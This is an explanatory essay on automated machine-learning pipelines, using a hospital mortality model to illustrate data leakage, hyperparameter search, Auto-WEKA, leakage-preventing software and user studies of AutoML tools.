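# Automating machine-learning pipelines: the human errors it prevents and the failures it introduces

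## What an automated machine-learning pipeline does

Machine learning builds a predictive model from past examples instead of hand-written rules. Each example pairs facts about a case, called features, with a recorded outcome. A learning algorithm fits a function from features to outcomes, and people then use that function to predict outcomes they do not yet know. The steps in this process form a pipeline: cleaning the data, constructing features, training, evaluating and releasing the model, and later retraining it. Automated machine learning (AutoML) software makes many of the choices in the pipeline by trying alternatives and returning the one with the best score.

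Suppose a hospital wants to predict, at admission, which patients will die during their stay. It has a table of 2,500 past admissions for building the model. Each row records the patient's age, blood pressure, laboratory results, diagnosis on arrival, and whether the patient survived. More past admissions are kept in a separate file that nobody opens until the end.

### From raw records to a working model

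The rows need preparation before use. Some patients have no lactate measurement, one has an age of 210, and several laboratory values are heavily skewed. Somebody has to correct or drop the impossible age, decide what to put in place of the missing lactates, and perhaps take logarithms of the skewed columns. A learning algorithm runs only after these steps. A decision tree, for example, repeatedly divides the patients by questions such as "is lactate above 4?" and assigns a prediction to each final group.

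*Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2024) works through a pipeline much like this one, with mean imputation (a missing value gets the average of the recorded ones), then a log transformation, then a tree. The finished model is all three steps, not just the tree. For a patient with features $x$ it computes $f_3(f_2(f_1(x)))$, where $f_1$ fills the gaps, $f_2$ takes logarithms and $f_3$ is the tree. So when a new patient arrives without a lactate result, the hospital has to use the average from the training admissions. Recalculating the average from this week's patients would change the model, and its measured performance might no longer hold.

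That average and the cut-off points in the tree are parameters, which the pipeline learns from data. A hyperparameter is a setting that a person or program must choose before training starts. In one widely used R package, the maximum depth of a tree can be set from 1 to 30, and the minimum number of cases in a final group is 7 by default. Data preparation has hyperparameters too, though people seldom call them that. They include whether to fill in missing values with the mean or the median, whether to take logarithms, and how extreme a value must be before the pipeline clips it. A configuration is one complete set of these choices.

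Not all of them belong in a search. Sauer and colleagues give the example of a real palliative care project, where the team fixed the tree's depth at 4 so that clinicians could use the result. They also advise against tuning any step that changes what the prediction means. Under that advice, the hospital would choose between predicting "death during the stay" and "death within 30 days" itself, rather than let software pick whichever was easier to predict.

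### Training, validation and test data

A deep enough tree can put every patient in a separate group and reproduce the recorded outcomes almost perfectly. Its error on those patients is therefore a very poor guide to its error on new ones. The usual solution is to hold some data back. The hospital trains each configuration on 2,000 admissions and compares configurations by their predictions on the other 500, which are its validation data. It uses the admissions in the separate file, its test data, only to estimate how the chosen model will do on new patients.

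Any single split involves a compromise, as Bischl, Binder and colleagues (2021) explain in *Hyperparameter Optimization*. Holding back more patients leaves fewer to learn from, so the model looks worse than one trained on all the data would, but holding back fewer makes the score noisier. Cross-validation eases the problem by reusing the data. In five-fold cross-validation, the hospital would cut its 2,500 admissions into five parts of 500, train on four, score on the fifth, repeat until each part had served once as validation data, and average the five scores. The split of 2,000 and 500 is one of those five rounds. Bischl and colleagues recommend five or ten folds for datasets of 500 to 50,000 cases, so by their rule the hospital should cross-validate rather than rely on one split.

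Splitting data randomly into training and validation sets assumes that the rows are independent, but hospital admissions often are not. If the model has to work at other hospitals, all of a hospital's admissions should go on the same side of the split. If it has to work next year, the validation admissions should come later than the training ones.

When software uses cross-validation scores to pick the best configuration, the winner's own score is too optimistic to report, because the software chose it for being high. Nested cross-validation addresses this by adding an outer loop, which sets aside one part of the data, runs the entire search by cross-validation on the rest, and scores the winner on the part set aside. The loop repeats this for each part in turn. This takes a lot of computation. With 100 configurations and five folds at both levels, the hospital would train 2,500 models during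 the searches and five more for the final scoring. The procedure only estimates performance, so the hospital has to run the search once more on all its data to get a model to use on the wards. The hospital's actual division into training, validation and test data applies the same idea with less computation, using one split at each level.

All of this fails if information crosses the boundaries. Leakage is the use, in building or scoring a model, of information that would not be available when the model makes real predictions. Sauer and colleagues follow Kapoor and Narayanan in dividing leakage into three types, and the hospital could introduce any of them. It might calculate the average lactate from all 2,500 admissions before splitting them, which would let the validation patients influence the training. A patient admitted in March and again in June might appear on both sides of the split.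 Or the table might include a column for transfer to palliative care, which is not available at admission because staff fill it in on the third day. A column like that raises the validation score, so an automated search will tend to select it.

### The problem that Auto-WEKA stated

WEKA is an open-source collection of learning algorithms. Its users had two decisions to make, which algorithm to run and how to set it, and earlier research had mostly treated them apart. Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Auto-WEKA*, joined them into one, the combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation problem:

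$$A^*_{\lambda^*} \in \underset{A^{(j)} \in \mathcal{A},\; \lambda \in \Lambda^{(j)}}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}\left(A^{(j)}_{\lambda},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{train}},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the list of available algorithms, $\Lambda^{(j)}$ is the set of possible settings for algorithm $j$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which measures how badly the algorithm does on validation part $i$ after training on the rest. Auto-WEKA uses the share of cases that the model misclassifies. The task is to find the combination of algorithm and settings with the lowest average validation loss over the $k$ folds. With the hospital's single split, $k$ is 1 and the sum has one term. *Bayesian Optimization for Simultaneous Selection of Machine Learning Algorithms and Hyperparameters* (2025) poses the problem in the same form, but maximises accuracy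 instead of minimising loss.

The formula minimises loss on validation data, which stands in for the loss on new patients that the hospital cares about.

Auto-WEKA handles the two decisions together by treating the choice of algorithm as another hyperparameter, at the root of a tree of choices. For example, the depth of a decision tree matters only if the algorithm chosen at the root is a decision tree. With 39 classification algorithms and a range of feature-selection methods, the full space has 786 hyperparameters. Even if each could take at most ten values, there would be more than $10^{47}$ combinations, which is too many to try them all, so the software has to search.

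### One search, step by step

Nearly every method of searching runs the same loop. For the hospital it might go like this.

1. **Propose.** The software picks a configuration: means for missing values, no logarithms, a decision tree of depth 4.
2. **Train.** It fits the whole pipeline, averages included, on the 2,000 training admissions.
3. **Score.** It predicts the outcome of the 500 validation admissions and counts the mistakes. Say there are 24.
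4. **Keep the best.** It records the configuration and its score. The first configuration becomes the incumbent, the best so far, and a later one has to beat it to take its place.

Suppose the second proposal, a logistic regression that fills in missing values with medians, makes 27 mistakes, so the incumbent stays. The third, a random forest, which combines the predictions of many trees, makes 22 and replaces it. The loop continues until the time budget runs out. The hospital then retrains the final incumbent on all 2,500 admissions and opens the test file once. The forest beat the tree by only two patients in 500. After many replacements on margins that small, the final incumbent can do worse on new patients than an earlier one, a problem called overtuning.

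The methods differ mainly in how they propose settings to try. Random search draws each setting independently from a range fixed beforehand. Bischl and colleagues call it a surprisingly strong baseline. It does well because it tries more distinct values of each hyperparameter than a grid does with the same number of training runs. If only one of two hyperparameters affects the score, a three-by-three grid tests three values of that hyperparameter in nine runs, whereas nine random draws test nine.

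Bayesian optimisation uses the record of earlier scores. It fits a second, cheap model that predicts, for any untried configuration, what the loss will be and how uncertain that prediction is. A common rule is then to propose the configuration with the largest expected improvement,

$$\mathrm{EI}(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\{c_{\min} - C(\lambda),\, 0\}\right],$$

where $c_{\min}$ is the best loss so far and $C(\lambda)$ the uncertain loss of configuration $\lambda$. The hospital's incumbent has an error of 4.4%. Suppose the cheap model predicts 4.5% for one candidate, a near copy of the incumbent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 5.0% for another in a part of the space that the search has hardly visited, with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the expected improvement is about 0.008 points for the near copy and 0.17 for the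 stranger. The software tries the stranger, although its predicted error is higher. The better-performing version of Auto-WEKA also draws every second configuration at random, in case the cheap model is misleading.

Thornton and colleagues tested the approach on 21 datasets against a random search over WEKA's basic algorithms. Auto-WEKA reached a lower cross-validation error on 20 of them, using 120 hours of processor time per dataset while random search used an average of 400. Auto-WEKA also had a larger space to search, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how each method proposes candidates. The advantage was smaller on test data, where Auto-WEKA beat both random search and a simple comparison of the algorithms at their default settings on 15 datasets, tied on three and lost on three. On a dataset of German credit applicants with 700 training cases, Auto-WEKA had a lower cross-validation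 error than the default settings (19.6% against 22.5%) but a slightly higher test error (28.3% against 27.3%).

### How much of the chain runs by itself

AutoML normally means searching a space that the tool's designers defined in advance, as Auto-WEKA does. The tool can return a bad configuration, but only one from that space. According to Google's *Automated Machine Learning (AutoML)*, a teaching module for developers, such tools commonly construct and select features, choose the algorithm and its hyperparameters, and evaluate the resulting metrics. The hospital still decides what to predict, which admissions to include, which loss to minimise and whether to use the result.

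The last stages of the pipeline, retraining and release, can run on a schedule. For example, a program might add the latest admissions to the training data each month, train a new model (with or without a new search), compare it with the one in service, and swap them if the score clears a threshold. Once someone has set that threshold, a new model can reach the wards without anyone having looked at it.

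A machine-learning agent is a language model that writes pipeline code, runs it, reads the output and revises the code, so it isn't limited to a fixed menu of options. *stratum* (Phani, Strauss and Schelter, 2026) describes a typical search, in which the agent profiles the data, generates several complete pipelines in Python, and then refines particular stages of the promising ones, guided by their scores on held-out data. This can take thousands of runs. The paper's system executes the code more efficiently and speeds up large searches by as much as 16.6 times, so an agent can score far more candidates against the same validation data in the same time. Some agents work alone from start to finish, while others handle one stage, such as feature construction, inside a pipeline that a person controls.

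An agent working from scratch follows the same loop as an AutoML tool. It proposes candidates, trains and scores them, and keeps the best. But the agent writes all of its code anew for each project, including the data splits and scoring. An AutoML tool comes with that splitting and scoring code already written, and its users share the benefit when somebody finds a mistake in it.

Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. This figure covers all kinds of software, not only pipelines, and measures the quantity of code, not its quality. By September, the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

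Two of Anthropic's experiments come closer to the search loop. In one, Claude has to speed up code that trains a small model, and the code must still pass fixed correctness checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026; a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times. In the other, agents worked on the open problem of how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over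 cleanly to models of the size Anthropic releases.

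## The human errors automation is meant to prevent, and how it prevents them

People who build pipelines by hand make four kinds of error that automation might prevent: they make mistakes in repeated steps, use the wrong methods, put more effort into some models than others, and lose track of what they tried. An analyst at the hospital could make all four in a week without seeing an error message.

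### The hospital model, built badly by hand

The analyst takes logarithms of the lactate column and trains a decision tree, which learns to classify patients as high-risk if the logarithm is above 1.39 (the logarithm of 4). The code that scores new patients is in a different file, and there the analyst forgets to take the logarithm. When a patient arrives with a lactate of 2, the tree compares 2 with 1.39 and wrongly puts the patient in the high-risk group, along with everyone else whose lactate is between 1.39 and 4. This error is a slip, because the analyst knows what the code should do but writes code that does something else.

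Slips can also cause leakage. *Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation Against Data Leakage in Machine Learning* (Urban, Subotić and Drobnjaković, 2025) describes a programmer who miscounted by one when splitting a table in two, so that one row ended up in both the training and the test data.

In a mistake of method, the code does what the analyst intended, but the intention is wrong. Our analyst averages the lactates before splitting off the validation patients, then ranks 300 laboratory columns by their correlation with death over all 2,500 admissions and keeps the best 20. The ranking is the more dangerous step because it uses the validation patients' outcomes. Some columns will match those outcomes by chance, which makes them more likely to be kept. Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022) show the effect on noise in *Data Leakage in Notebooks*. They generated 200 cases with 10,000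 random features and random outcomes, and selected 25 features before splitting the data. The model scored 76% on its test data, where guessing would score 50%.

Deaths are rare, so the analyst may also create artificial patients by blending the records of similar patients who died, a method called SMOTE. If the analyst does this before splitting the data, an artificial patient in the training data can be a near copy of a real one in the validation data. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) cites a demonstration of this on a dataset about births.

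Avoiding other mistakes depends more on knowing the hospital than on knowing statistics. Suppose the "diagnosis on arrival" column holds billing codes. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (2025) describes a patient who arrives with unspecified abdominal pain, turns out to have appendicitis, and dies days later after septic shock and a cardiac arrest. On the first day, staff know only about the pain, but the hospital finalises the billing codes after discharge, so they also include the later diagnoses.

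The analyst also puts uneven effort into tuning the models. The analyst believes that random forests suit this problem and tries 60 settings of one, but runs the logistic regression baseline only once, at its default settings. The best forest makes 18 mistakes on the validation patients and the regression makes 27. The analyst can't tell whether the difference comes from the algorithm, the 59 extra attempts, or both.

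The analyst does all this in a notebook, whose code cells can be edited and rerun in any order. By Friday the analyst has overwritten most of the 60 settings and no longer knows whether the winning forest was the fifth attempt or the last. A colleague can't discount the winner's score for the number of attempts, because there is no record of how many there were.

### How common the errors are

Researchers have counted leakage more carefully than any other error. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected reviews in which researchers had checked machine-learning papers in their own fields. Twenty reviews from 17 fields reported errors in 329 papers, and every review found leakage. The journal version, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), lowered the count to 294. The running list on Princeton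 University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* page, last updated in May 2024, has 648 papers from 41 reviews in 30 fields. Since 2022, the list's count of affected papers has fallen from 62 to 16 for one radiology review and from 30 to 22 for one computer security review.

A total like 648 depends heavily on how many papers the reviewers checked. Twenty of the 41 reviews also report how many papers they examined. Together, those 20 reviews examined 1,014 papers and found pitfalls in 560, or 55%. The rate ranged from 15% in a neuroimaging review to 100% in a satellite imaging review, and one review of legal prediction accounted for 156 of the 560.

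These numbers could understate or overstate the problem. Kapoor and Narayanan call their survey a lower bound, because fields use different names for the same errors and most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, an essay about the survey, calls the total of about 650 a vast underestimate. But the survey lists a field only if someone has found errors in it, so 55% is not an estimate for machine-learning science as a whole.

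More recent reviews of single topics have found similar problems. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026) rated leakage as high in 14 of the 19 papers it compared. *Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)* (2026) found that researchers often selected features on the full dataset before cross-validation, as the hospital's analyst did.

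Public code offers a broader sample than published papers. Yang and colleagues wrote a program that reads a notebook without running it and traces how data flow from loading to training and scoring. It separates operations that treat each row on its own, such as a logarithm, from operations that combine rows, such as an average. It reports preprocessing leakage if the training data depend on a combined quantity computed partly from test rows. It also reports overlap, where test rows appear in the training data, and repeated testing, where the notebook uses all its test data more than once. They ran it on 107,603 notebooks from GitHub repositories created in September 2021. The table gives the percentage of notebooks with each kind of report.

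| Notebooks | Number | Preprocessing | Overlap | Repeated testing | Any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 107,603 | 12.3 | 6.5 | 18.5 | 29.6 |
| Course assignments | 7,576 | 13.9 | 7.4 | 22.0 | 33.0 |
| Popular (10 or more stars) | 920 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 15.9 | 20.9 |
| Tutorials | 1,157 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 11.3 | 16.2 |

The true rate is probably higher than 29.6%. When the researchers checked 100 random notebooks by hand, they found leakage in 40. The program had detected only 40 of the 59 separate problems in the notebooks it could process, with one false alarm. Some of its warnings about repeated testing may be wrong, though, because a notebook's author may keep the real test data elsewhere.

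The hand check also showed that leakage is hard to see. The researcher who labelled the 100 notebooks got seven wrong at first, despite looking only for leakage. Across the whole collection, the operation that caused preprocessing leakage was an average of 293 lines of code away from where the model trained on the result.

Urban and colleagues found a far lower rate with NBLyzer, another program that analyses notebooks without running them. They applied it to 2,111 notebooks from four competitions on Kaggle, a site for data science contests. It raised 27 alarms, and four data scientists at Microsoft judged 25 of them to be real. Those 25 came from 16 notebooks, less than 1% of the total. By contrast, Yang and colleagues reported preprocessing leakage in about 56% of 670 notebooks from two Kaggle competitions.

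The two groups looked for different things in different places, which probably explains part of the gap. Yang and colleagues observe that competitors often join the training file to the unlabelled test file before preprocessing, which the format of those two contests allows. NBLyzer does not look for repeated testing, and in this experiment it followed sequences of at most five cells, in notebooks that averaged 24 cells. Its low count is good evidence that its alarms are reliable, but it is poor evidence that leakage is rare, because the data scientists checked only the alarms and nobody knows how many leaks the program missed.

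Unequal tuning is harder to count. Researchers can leave the baseline's tuning out of a paper, and proving that it mattered takes a new experiment in which both methods get the same search. *Leakage-free evaluation of task-aware Nyström sampling for IoMT intrusion detection* (2026), which concerns attacks on networked medical devices, reviewed earlier work on two benchmarks. It found no study that compared its type of lightweight model both with simple baselines and with a more complex rival given equal search effort. The review was informal and the gap is narrow, so this finding doesn't show how often unequal tuning occurs.

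A well-documented case of leakage comes from civil war prediction, where Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined four papers in which complex models had beaten logistic regression. One research team had filled in missing values in the training and test data together, two had incorrectly reused a dataset with filled-in values, and one had used features that were proxies for the outcome. After correction, the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression in any of the four papers. None of the errors was visible from reading the papers. Because the cause was leakage rather than tuning, the case doesn't show how many other advances depend on a poorly tuned baseline.

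Records can also be lost or garbled. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) cites a check by Fazekas and Kovács of 100 highly cited papers, which found inconsistent performance figures in about 30%. For example, a model tested on 500 patients can have an accuracy of 95.4% or 95.6%, but not 95.5%, which would require 477.5 correct predictions. Readers can tell from an impossible figure that something went wrong, but not whether someone mistyped a number, lost a result or made a faulty calculation.

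### What the software does instead

Software prevents preprocessing leakage by treating the preparation steps as part of the model. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, the user wraps all the steps in an object called a pipeline and passes it to the cross-validation routine. In each fold, the routine calculates averages, scales and feature rankings from the training part alone and applies them unchanged to the validation part. With five folds, the hospital gets five slightly different lactate averages, and a sixth when it retrains on all 2,500 admissions. The 20 selected columns may also differ between folds. The same pipeline later scores new patients, so nobody has to remember to apply the logarithm to their data.

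Yang and colleagues call the goal non-interference, meaning that the training process must not depend in any way on the data used to evaluate the model. For example, if the training values are 3 and 9 and the test values are 9 and 15, rescaling all four together to a range of 0 to 1 turns the training values into 0 and 0.5. If the 15 is changed to a 9, the training values become 0 and 1, even though only a test value changed. If the software instead computes the scale from the training values alone, they become 0 and 1 whatever the test data contain.

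Software can also give competing methods equal search budgets by running the same search on the forest and the regression, with the same folds and either the same number of configurations or the same computing time. Neither measure is neutral, because sixty configurations cover a regression with one hyperparameter much more thoroughly than a forest with six, and equal time allows more attempts for whichever algorithm trains faster. Still, setting a budget before seeing any scores, and then reporting it, is better than extending the search until the preferred method wins.

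An ordinary AutoML search doesn't provide this. Bayesian optimisation uses most of its runs on whatever looks promising, which helps it find a good model but leaves the other algorithms less tuned. If Auto-WEKA returns a forest, the hospital has a candidate model but can't conclude that forests beat regressions on its data.

Search software can also log every configuration it tries with its score, random seed and data version, including the failures that a person would delete. Experiment-tracking tools such as MLflow keep similar records for hand-written pipelines. But a log only helps people who read it afterwards. Roth (2026) points out in *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* that tracking tools leave an audit trail but don't block an invalid evaluation.

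Roth's alternative is software that refuses to run the invalid step. The "grammar" is a set of eight operations with rules about how they combine, and Roth has written versions in Python and R. The operations are `split`, `cv` (which sets up cross-validation), `prepare`, `fit`, `predict`, `evaluate`, `explain` and `assess`. They obey four constraints:

1. The user can assess a given set of test data only once.
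2. Preparation comes after the split and happens separately in each fold.
3. Each operation accepts only suitable input, so the user cannot train on test data or evaluate a model that doesn't exist yet.
4. Training accepts only data that came out of `split`.

The software enforces these rules with a register. When `split` divides a table, it computes a fingerprint from the contents of each part and stores it with a training, validation or test label. Later operations look up the fingerprint before they run. `evaluate` works on validation data and can run any number of times, while the register counts the calls. `assess` works on test data and marks it as used, so a second call fails, even for a different model.

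Scikit-learn and two similar R libraries, tidymodels and mlr3, already refit the data preparation steps in each fold if the user works through their pipeline objects. None of them prevents users from evaluating on the test data more than once. Tidymodels comes closest with its `last_fit` function, which is meant for a single final evaluation, but users can bypass it without getting an error.

### The same model under the rules

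Suppose the analyst starts again with Roth's software. Calling `prepare` on the whole table fails, so the analyst has to split the data first. The software then calculates the lactate average within each fold, and the 300 columns can be ranked within each fold too. The logarithm becomes part of the fitted model. The grammar has no rule about equal budgets, but the analyst chooses to give the forest and the regression 60 configurations each. This time the best forest makes 20 mistakes and the best regression 21, so most of the forest's earlier lead is gone. The register shows 120 evaluations on the validation data. The analyst retrains the forest on the combined training and validation data and assesses it once on the test data. The result is disappointing, so the analyst tries the regression on the same test data and gets an error.

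Several of the original errors could still go undetected. If the analyst fills in the missing lactates with ordinary Python code before calling `split`, the software cannot detect this. Roth acknowledges this gap for features that people construct by hand. Yet the paper lists selecting features before the split among the workflows that the grammar rejects. It is hard to see how the grammar would reject this if the analyst passes the reduced table to `split`, which registers whatever it receives. The billing codes also go undetected, because the software treats them like any other column.

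An analyst can also get around the limit of one assessment by restarting the session, which clears the register, or by splitting the same admissions again with a different random seed, which produces a test set with a new fingerprint. An honest analyst is unlikely to do either by accident, but an automatic retraining job that opens a new session every month will clear the register each time. Roth leaves a register that lasts across sessions to future work.

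### Testing the argument for automation

IBM's *What is AutoML?* makes the usual claim that traditional pipelines are "prone to human error". Google bases its case for AutoML on repetitive work and scarce skills instead. The argument that automation reduces errors has three premises: errors arise in repeated manual steps, software repeats a step identically, and a check written once covers every run.

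The first premise is true of slips such as the forgotten logarithm, but it fits leakage less well. In 22 of the 41 reviews on Kapoor and Narayanan's list, at least one pitfall depends on what the data mean: a feature that would not be available at prediction time, related cases on both sides of the split, data in the wrong time order, or an unrepresentative sample. People make these errors once, when they decide what the table should contain, rather than because they are tired of repeating a step. AutoML tools usually start from a finished table, after those decisions have been made.

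Software repeats a step identically as long as the code and its version stay fixed. An AutoML tool therefore repeats steps identically between updates, but a machine-learning agent can split the data correctly in one run and incorrectly in another. Even within Roth's grammar, the same call for a random forest with the same seed runs different underlying code in Python and in R, so the scores will differ.

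The third premise has the least support, because a check covers only the work people pass through it. In Yang and colleagues' collection, only 5.5% of notebooks used pipeline objects, and 18.1% of those still had preprocessing leakage, often because people had left some of the preparation outside the pipeline. The rate for all notebooks was lower, at 12.3%, but many notebooks do no preparation that could leak. Among notebooks that rescale their data, the rate was 32.9%. Pipelines may well help, but they are clearly not sufficient, and people who choose to use them probably differ from those who don't. Separate checking tools have the same limitation. *LeakageDetector* (2025) builds on Yang and colleagues' method and works inside a code editor, so it can help only people who install it.

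Even if automation reduces the number of errors, the benefit depends on which errors it removes. In Roth's companion study of 2,047 datasets, *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), rescaling before the split barely changed measured performance, while choosing among models by their test scores changed it considerably. The safeguard that most libraries offer is refitting the data preparation in each fold. Much of what this prevents is harmless, apart from selecting features by their relation to the outcome. Reusing test data is a more serious error, and most libraries leave it to the user to avoid.

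Roth has not yet tested whether people who use the grammar make fewer errors, but proposes an experiment with 25 students in each group. If the experiment finds no difference, Roth writes, the grammar is "correct but practically inert". Roth also develops and distributes the software, which is another reason for somebody else to run the test.

### When a default is wrong

The most serious objection to the argument is that if software repeats every step identically, it also repeats a wrong step in every project that uses it.

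Suppose 100 hospitals build models by hand and each has a 30% chance of leaking data, roughly the rate at which Yang and colleagues' program reported leakage. If the hospitals err independently, about 30 of the models will be faulty, and almost certainly between 15 and 45. Now suppose all 100 adopt the same tool, with a 10% chance that one of its defaults causes leakage. The expected number of faulty models falls from 30 to 10, but the actual number will be either 0 or 100. A shared fault is also harder to discover, because a hospital that gets 99% accuracy has less reason to check its code when its neighbours get 99% too than when they get 85%.

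Some tools have such defaults. By default, scikit-learn's standard splitting function shuffles the rows before dividing them, which is wrong for a hospital that wants to predict next year's deaths. The same library's search tool reports the winning model's cross-validation score as `best_score_`, and a user who publishes that number as the model's accuracy is just using what the tool displayed. IBM describes AutoML as finding the model that performs best "on the training and test datasets" and then selecting it for deployment. This may just be loose wording, but a tool that worked that way would make the repeated-testing error for every customer.

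But human errors are less independent than the objection assumes, because people copy code. Yang and colleagues' analysis flagged leakage in one in six tutorials and one in five popular notebooks, and a mistake in either can spread to many readers. In civil war prediction, the error in two of the four papers came from reusing a dataset that already had its missing values filled in. Copied errors are also harder to fix than a faulty library default. The library's maintainers can correct the default in one release, but correcting a tutorial doesn't fix the projects that have already copied from it.

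Machine-learning agents may combine the two problems, since they learned to write code largely from public examples. Roth argues that a language model asked for a classifier will choose between models on the test data, because most of the examples it learned from do so. Roth gives no measurement of this, and Yang and colleagues' program reported repeated testing in 18.5% of notebooks, which does not support "most". An agent that repeated the mistake at that rate would still make it in many projects, and there would be no single default for a maintainer to correct.

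One protection against both kinds of error is to keep the test data away from whoever, or whatever, builds the model. Yang and colleagues recommend this for outsourced projects, where an outside evaluator can hold the test data and score the finished model once. A bad default in the hospital's tool then can't leak test rows, because the tool never has them. This arrangement is more demanding, because the evaluator has to understand the data well enough to split them properly and can't keep reporting scores back to the developers. It also depends on the evaluator's data being right. If the evaluator's file contains the same finalised billing codes, the model will score well on it too, and will fail only when it is used on patients whose codes don't exist yet.

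## What trials and interviews show about people using automated tools

Roth's experiment on whether software prevents errors is still only a proposal, but other researchers have watched people build models with automated tools or interviewed them about it. Their studies provide fairly good evidence that people finish sooner with these tools, at least when training and tuning models. There is weaker evidence that the resulting models score better, and little evidence that people make fewer errors.

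### Data scientists with a tool or a notebook

In *AutoDS*, Wang, Andres and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 30 professional data scientists at a multinational technology company to two groups, 15 using a prototype AutoML tool and 15 using a Python notebook. Each participant had up to 30 minutes to build the best model they could to predict heart disease. They all used the same table, which listed 13 features for each of 303 patients and whether the patient had the disease. The researchers measured model quality by ROC AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

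The tool chose the data preparation, algorithm and hyperparameters, and ranked up to eight finished pipelines on a leaderboard. The notebook group wrote their own code, but the data and libraries were already loaded, and the notebook contained instructions and five suggested algorithms.

| Measure | Tool | Notebook |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to first results | 4.3 (eight pipelines) | 15.0 (one model) |
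| Minutes searching the web for help | 0.9 | 6.4 |
| Average ROC AUC | 0.919 | 0.899 (eight people only) |
| People who made an error | 0 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Confidence in the final model, out of 5 | 2.4 | 3.3 |

The tool produced models faster, but it didn't shorten the sessions much. Its users still spent an average of 29 of their 30 minutes on the task, including almost ten studying the leaderboard and another four looking at individual pipelines. Wang and colleagues warn against citing the result as a 300% gain in productivity.

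The difference in scores is less convincing. Wang and colleagues left out the seven notebook users who made errors, so they compared 15 tool users with eight notebook users, which were no longer the groups created by random assignment. The 15 tool users also chose from the same eight pipelines, and at most four of them submitted an edited version. Their scores were therefore bound to be similar, but the significance test treats them as 15 independent results.

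The test data must also have been small. If a participant held out 60 of the 303 patients, the standard error of a score near 0.9 would be about 0.04, twice the difference between the groups. The fastest notebook user finished in 17.9 minutes with a score of 0.923, above the tool group's average.

The difference in errors is too large to put down to luck. If the tool had made no difference, all seven people who made errors would have been in the notebook group only about 0.3% of the time. But the errors were narrow. Some participants reported a different metric from the one in the instructions, and others forgot to hold out any data and reported the score on their training data. Wang and colleagues mention only two people who forgot to hold out data, and both would have been in the notebook group 24% of the time by chance alone.

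The tool split the data and calculated ROC AUC automatically, so its users had little opportunity to get either step wrong. This supports the argument that automation prevents slips in repeated steps. The trial could not test much beyond that, because everyone started from a finished table and nobody had to work out whether a column would be available at prediction time or whether the same patient appeared twice. Wang and colleagues also didn't count it as an error when someone in either group picked the best of several models and reported the score used to choose it.

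### Why a better score does not show fewer errors

The participants who forgot to split their data reported very high scores. If Wang and colleagues had averaged everyone's scores without reading the code, those errors would have made the notebook group look better.

A reported score reflects both how well the model will do on new cases and any distortion from errors in the pipeline. Suppose the hospital's analyst builds a forest that uses no leaked data and makes 20 mistakes on the 500 validation patients. An automated search finds the leaked column for transfer to palliative care and returns a forest that makes nine. The automated model scores better because its pipeline has an additional error, the use of the leaked column. Removing the column would fix that error but make the score worse.

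Other errors do not affect the validation score. For example, the analyst who forgot the logarithm made that mistake in the code that scores new patients, which ran only after validation. Comparing scores therefore can't replace counting errors, which requires reading the code, checking where the columns came from, and preferably running the finished models on data that neither the tool nor its user has seen.

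Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to the quality of their models. The notebook users rated their confidence at 3.3 out of 5 on average, although almost half had made an error. The tool users averaged 2.4, even though all 15 said they wanted to use the tool in their daily work. Wang and colleagues suggest that people trust a model more when they have put effort into writing it.

### Clinicians who could not write code

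In a 2019 study by Livia Faes and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health*, two physicians with no deep learning experience built medical image classifiers after ten hours of self-study (Health Imaging, *Non-experts can create AI to classify radiology images*). They used Google Cloud AutoML Vision (Ophthalmology Times, *code free deep learning the next phase of ai enabled healthcare*). Their models were comparable to state-of-the-art ones at telling two classes of image apart, but did less well on images from outside sources.

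This feasibility study shows that clinicians can build models with the tool, but two people are too few to show how often they would succeed. The study also had no comparison group of clinicians or engineers working on the same images without the tool, so it can't show what the tool added. The models' weaker performance on outside images might mean that they had learned quirks of the original images, or only that the new patients and cameras were different, so it doesn't prove that the physicians made a mistake.

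Clinicians have since built more models this way. In *Automated machine learning model for fundus image classification by health-care professionals*, one ophthalmologist with no coding experience used Google's and Amazon's platforms to classify 14,277 photographs of the retina. The paper describes a random division of the images into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. With data like these, it is important to keep both of a patient's eyes in the same part, because otherwise the model can train on the left eye and be tested on the right. The platform can't prevent this unless somebody specifies which images come from the same patient.

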